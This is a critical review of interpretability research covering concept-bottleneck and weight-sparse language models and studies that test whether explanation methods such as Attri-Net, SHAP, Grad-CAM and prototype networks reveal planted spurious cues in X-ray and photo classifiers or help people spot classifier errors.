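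Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that its model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (pieces of text), performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests that the concept layer did not ruin the model, but the models differ in other ways too, and better data or a better training recipe could hide a loss in performance from the concepts. According to the Guide Labs software page, the first release contained no training code, so outsiders could not simply train the same model without its concept layer for comparison.

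Guide Labs also rejects the idea that making a model interpretable makes it less capable. It trained models of different sizes, with computing budgets that varied by a factor of about a thousand, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that both capability and interpretability improved with scale. That is encouraging, but opaque models also improve with scale, so the gap in capability between the two kinds could stay the same or even widen.

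It is also unclear how strict the bottleneck is. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that forces every prediction through concepts people can understand, but the software page lists a small correction term that makes the reconstruction more exact. If the prediction uses this term, some information bypasses the concepts. Other designs include such a bypass openly. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes one where adversarial training has a more useful purpose than making pictures look real. It removes information about the named concepts from the unnamed pathway.

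### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, built in a different property, sparsity. They trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each unit has few connections and a person can trace them. This doesn't require anyone to choose a list of concepts. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed everything the model didn't need. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those left in ordinary, dense models. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network could not replace it.

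The two kinds of model had a similar loss on general text, which makes the comparison of circuits fair. But matching the loss doesn't account for the extra computation or units the sparse model needed to reach it, which a developer would have to provide.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers had an interpretation that passed its tests, far more than in dense models. One of the dense models compared was Pythia-70m, which is over a hundred times smaller than Steerling, so we can infer little from this result about the largest models.

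Gao and colleagues also found a way to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the internal representations of the two, so that a network made of layers from both still works. A developer could then keep the dense model and study it through the sparse one. The sparse model would then be a post-hoc explanation, and its users would again have to ask how closely it matches the dense model.

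## Whether explanations reveal a classifier's mistakes

Researchers can test whether explanations expose mistakes by training a classifier to have a known fault. They usually add a cue, such as a piece of text, to many of the training images of one class. The classifier learns to predict the class from the text, so a good explanation should point to the text. Accuracy won't reveal the fault if the test images contain the same cue, because the classifier gets the right answers by relying on it.

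### A text label on chest X-rays

Sun and colleagues tested Attri-Net in their 2024 paper by adding the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert X-rays with cardiomegaly and training the model on the altered dataset. The text was clearly legible in the positive class centre for cardiomegaly, the typical map that forms part of the model's global explanation.

They also measured how strongly the centre highlighted the text:

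$$\text{confounder sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cue pixels among the strongest 10\% of the explanation}}{\text{all cue pixels}}$$

The score was 0.747, so about three quarters of the text's pixels were among the strongest tenth. If the strongest pixels were scattered at random, the score would be about 0.1.

The global explanation also revealed an unintended side effect. The text appeared faintly in the class centres for oedema, although Sun and colleagues had added it only to X-rays with cardiomegaly. They suggest that the two diseases are correlated. If many patients with oedema also have an enlarged heart, many of their X-rays contain the text, so the text helps to predict oedema too.

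A class centre suits this cue because the text is always in the same place, so averaging doesn't blur it. Sun and colleagues tested only Attri-Net, since the other methods in their paper don't provide global explanations. But one could average a post-hoc method's maps over all the patients with cardiomegaly, and the text might show up there too.

Sun and colleagues then retrained the model with guidance, using a mask that covered the centre of the image and left out the text. Confounder sensitivity fell to 0.002, and the text disappeared from the class centre. They could design this mask because they knew where the text was. The guidance loss also directly penalises whatever the map shows outside the mask, so the low score mainly confirms that training minimised this loss.

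The paper reports only that the explanation changed, which doesn't prove that the predictions no longer depend on the text. The generator still receives the whole X-ray, and it could respond to the text by darkening the edges of the heart, as in the portable scanner example. Ruling this out would require erasing the text from the test images and checking whether the predictions change.

### Three cues and six methods

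An earlier study with the same measure did compare Attri-Net with post-hoc methods. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, noted that they knew of no evidence that built-in explanations are better at exposing false cues. They trained Attri-Net and a ResNet-50 to recognise cardiomegaly and planted one of three cues that resemble real faults in X-rays:

- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
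- bright vertical lines, like those that foreign material in the scanner can cause
- a slanted dark area that hides part of the lower image

They added the cue to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images, using the same share in the training and test sets. The two classifiers had similar AUCs, which rose with the share of marked images and almost reached 1 at 100%, so the most flawed classifiers looked best by the usual measure.

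Besides confounder sensitivity, Sun and colleagues measured how similar the explanations of an X-ray were with and without the cue. This was needed because a method that highlighted the lower left corner of every image would get a perfect sensitivity score for the tag. They used only X-rays for which adding or removing the cue changed the predicted class, and at most 100 per test.

Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low similarity. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines. It scores whole patches of the image, and a small tag probably fits inside one patch, while a long line crosses many. For the lines, only Attri-Net's maps showed the cue in a way a person could understand.

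The gradient-based methods, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, did poorly. Guided Backpropagation's sensitivity scores were similar whether or not the training data contained the cue, which fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly change when a network's weights are random. Neither of the other two methods, LIME and Gifsplanation, matched SHAP or Attri-Net.

This is the most direct evidence that a GAN-based built-in explanation can compete with post-hoc ones, but it favours Attri-Net only slightly. Attri-Net, which the researchers had helped to develop, was the only model with built-in explanations in the comparison. They had planned to include a second, CoDA-Net, but dropped it because it needed lengthy tuning for each experiment.

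The methods also explained different classifiers. SHAP's maps of the ResNet-50 tended to highlight only the cue, while Attri-Net's maps also highlighted signs of cardiomegaly. Sun and colleagues point out that both sets of maps could be accurate, because the ResNet-50 may have relied on the cue alone while Attri-Net combined it with real evidence.

The rule for choosing X-rays may also conflict with Sun and colleagues' claim that sensitivity should be zero for a classifier trained without the cue. If they applied the rule to this classifier too, they scored it only on X-rays where adding the cue changed its prediction, and a correct explanation of those predictions should highlight the cue. Some results for the 100% setting are also missing because no prediction changed, which is odd for classifiers that seem to rely so heavily on the cue.

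### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

The researchers in these experiments knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether post-hoc explanations also help people who don't. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They called a classifier faulty if adding the cue made it assign more than 85% of images from other classes to the class associated with the cue, and clean if this happened for fewer than 10%.

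The first test compared saliency maps of images containing the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The score measures visual similarity, where 1 means identical. A useful method should score high for the faulty classifier and low for the clean one. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty | Hand X-rays, clean | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, clean |
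|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag for the faulty classifier, but they also highlighted it when the classifier did not use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map looked more like the ideal map for the clean classifier than for the faulty one. A user who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound classifier was faulty. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

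Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one, where no correct map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two classifiers' maps for these images and concluded that the maps would not alert the user. For three of the methods, however, the maps' similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they count as weak. But the maps of two separately trained clean classifiers might differ just as much, and the paper does not include that comparison.

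In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticise these similarity scores. On images of simple shapes, an ideal map scored 1.000 on the test with the known cue, but a map of pure noise scored 0.965. They replaced the scores with a detector, a network that predicts whether an explanation came from a faulty or a clean classifier. They trained it on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on explanations from 30 others of each kind.

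With saliency maps, the detector was right 79.9% of the time when the cue was a small square and 83.1% when it was a stripe, compared with 50% for guessing. For images from the affected class that did not contain the cue, it was right 83.7% and 90.1% of the time, respectively. The maps therefore contain traces of an unseen cue, though Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often can't perceive them. The detector also had a great advantage over any user because it had learned from 140 labelled classifiers, some with the same cue and some without it.

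Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had been warned about possible false cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a property the user names. The table shows the median ratings.

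| Explanation | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations works without a warning. That is slightly too harsh, because unwarned participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty classifier a 3 and the clean one a 4, while those without explanations gave both a 4. The explanations raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier.

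This study did not include a built-in explanation. Attri-Net's class centre could partly help, because it summarises the whole training set, so the user doesn't have to pick an image that contains the cue. But nobody has tested whether someone who hadn't been warned would notice "CXR-ROOM1" in it. Natural cues may also be harder to see than planted text. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave no clearly outlined mark. The failures with the blurred background suggest that a map would be much less useful for such a cue.

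### Predicting what the classifier will say

Mertes and colleagues tested their GANterfactual images on 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant saw either counterfactual images, LIME maps or maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network to the pixels. For each of 12 X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis and then predicted whether the classifier would label the image "pneumonia". After each answer, they learned the classifier's label.

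The table shows the counterfactual group's advantage as an effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. Values around 0.5 count as medium and values above 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
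| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |

The very large effect on prediction is partly due to the task. A counterfactual shows the X-ray changed towards the opposite class, so if the lungs become clearer as the participant moves the slider, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia. The participant can get the answer without understanding how the classifier reached it. LIME and LRP maps highlight regions, which doesn't reveal the answer in this way.

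The written descriptions are better evidence of understanding. Two annotators gave participants points for mentioning that the classifier relies on cloudy areas in the lungs, and a third settled disagreements. Participants shown LIME or LRP maps often named organs or regions, such as the abdomen, instead. Mertes and colleagues think counterfactuals help most when the important feature is a texture, as it is here, but they make no claim about other tasks.

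More trust was not necessarily a good outcome. The researchers had chosen the 12 X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on six, no better than chance. The LIME group trusted it about as much as the counterfactual group did, but was much worse at predicting its answers. Mertes and colleagues suspect that the LIME group's trust was unjustified, but the counterfactual group's trust may have been unjustified too. The researchers did not ask participants to judge whether the classifier was right.

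All three explanations were post-hoc, so the results don't show whether building an explanation into the classifier would help. They do suggest that a generated image can be easier to understand than a heat map. This is relevant to Attri-Net because its generator also produces a counterfactual, although users normally see only the weighted map.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to find a classifier's mistakes, and compared post-hoc with built-in explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. The post-hoc method was Grad-CAM. One of the three built-in models was BagNet, which scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores for each class, so its heat map shows the exact sum behind the prediction.

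The other two were prototype networks, which Rudin gives as an example of interpretable image classifiers. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes (patches of training images) per bird species. ProtoTree uses its prototypes for the yes-or-no questions in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the other, they saw explanations for four classes and picked the class they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows the results for birds, in percent.

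| Method | Believed, model right | Believed, model wrong | Picked correct class, model right | Picked correct class, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| BagNet (built-in) | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 | 32.0 |
| ProtoPNet (built-in) | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 | not reported |
| ProtoTree (built-in) | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 | not reported |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. BagNet and ProtoPNet did better at making people doubt wrong predictions, with gaps of 18.0 and 19.6 percentage points between the first two columns, compared with 5.2 for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM was clearly ahead when participants had to pick the correct class and the model was right.

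That lead disappeared when the model was wrong, and participants with Grad-CAM did little better than guessing. They still identified the model's predicted class 53.6% of the time. The maps seem to convey the model's prediction, which helps people find the correct class only when that prediction is right.

The built-in models' advantage at raising doubt isn't stable either. With ImageNet photographs, participants believed 66.0% of BagNet's correct predictions and 64.4% of its wrong ones, a gap of only 1.6 points, compared with 15.6 points for Grad-CAM. A general claim that built-in explanations are better or worse at exposing errors would therefore not hold across datasets.

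BagNet's maps are faithful, since they account exactly for its predictions. Users fail because the maps for the leading classes look too similar for them to pick the one with the most evidence. With the prototype networks, the problem is that people and networks disagree about what looks alike. Participants' similarity ratings had a correlation of just 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores.

Kim and colleagues simplified the prototype explanations because ProtoTree's full tree has 511 decisions and overwhelmed people in a pilot study. Participants saw most of the network's path and made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE separates the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, so people don't follow the process the network uses. The full explanation might therefore give different results, though following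 it would take more time and patience.

Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well Grad-CAM's maps located the object and how confident participants were in the prediction. This casts doubt on the common practice of evaluating heat maps by how well they locate the object. Attri-Net's disease sensitivity also measures location, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that the maps help a doctor notice errors.

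Participants still liked having explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. The participants were lay people identifying birds and everyday objects, and Kim and colleagues say an ideal study would involve experts using the system for their own work. Sun and colleagues call for studies with people as a crucial step before Attri-Net can enter clinical use.

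### A test for the concept learner

Garg and colleagues planted no cues and did not ask anyone to use their explanations. Results for other built-in models can't replace these tests, because they differ between models even on the same birds. In HIVE, the share of participants who picked the correct class ranged from 33.8% to 54.5% across three such models. Attri-Net's success with planted cues is even less informative about Garg and colleagues' model, whose concepts lie on a side branch.

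Their model would, however, allow a cleaner comparison than any of these studies. One could add a small white square to most of the deer photographs in CIFAR-10, train the model, and confirm that erasing the square changes the labels. One group of participants would then see the strongest concepts for each prediction, and another would see Grad-CAM maps of the output layer. Both groups would judge the same labels from the same network, so differences between classifiers could not explain why one group noticed the square more often.
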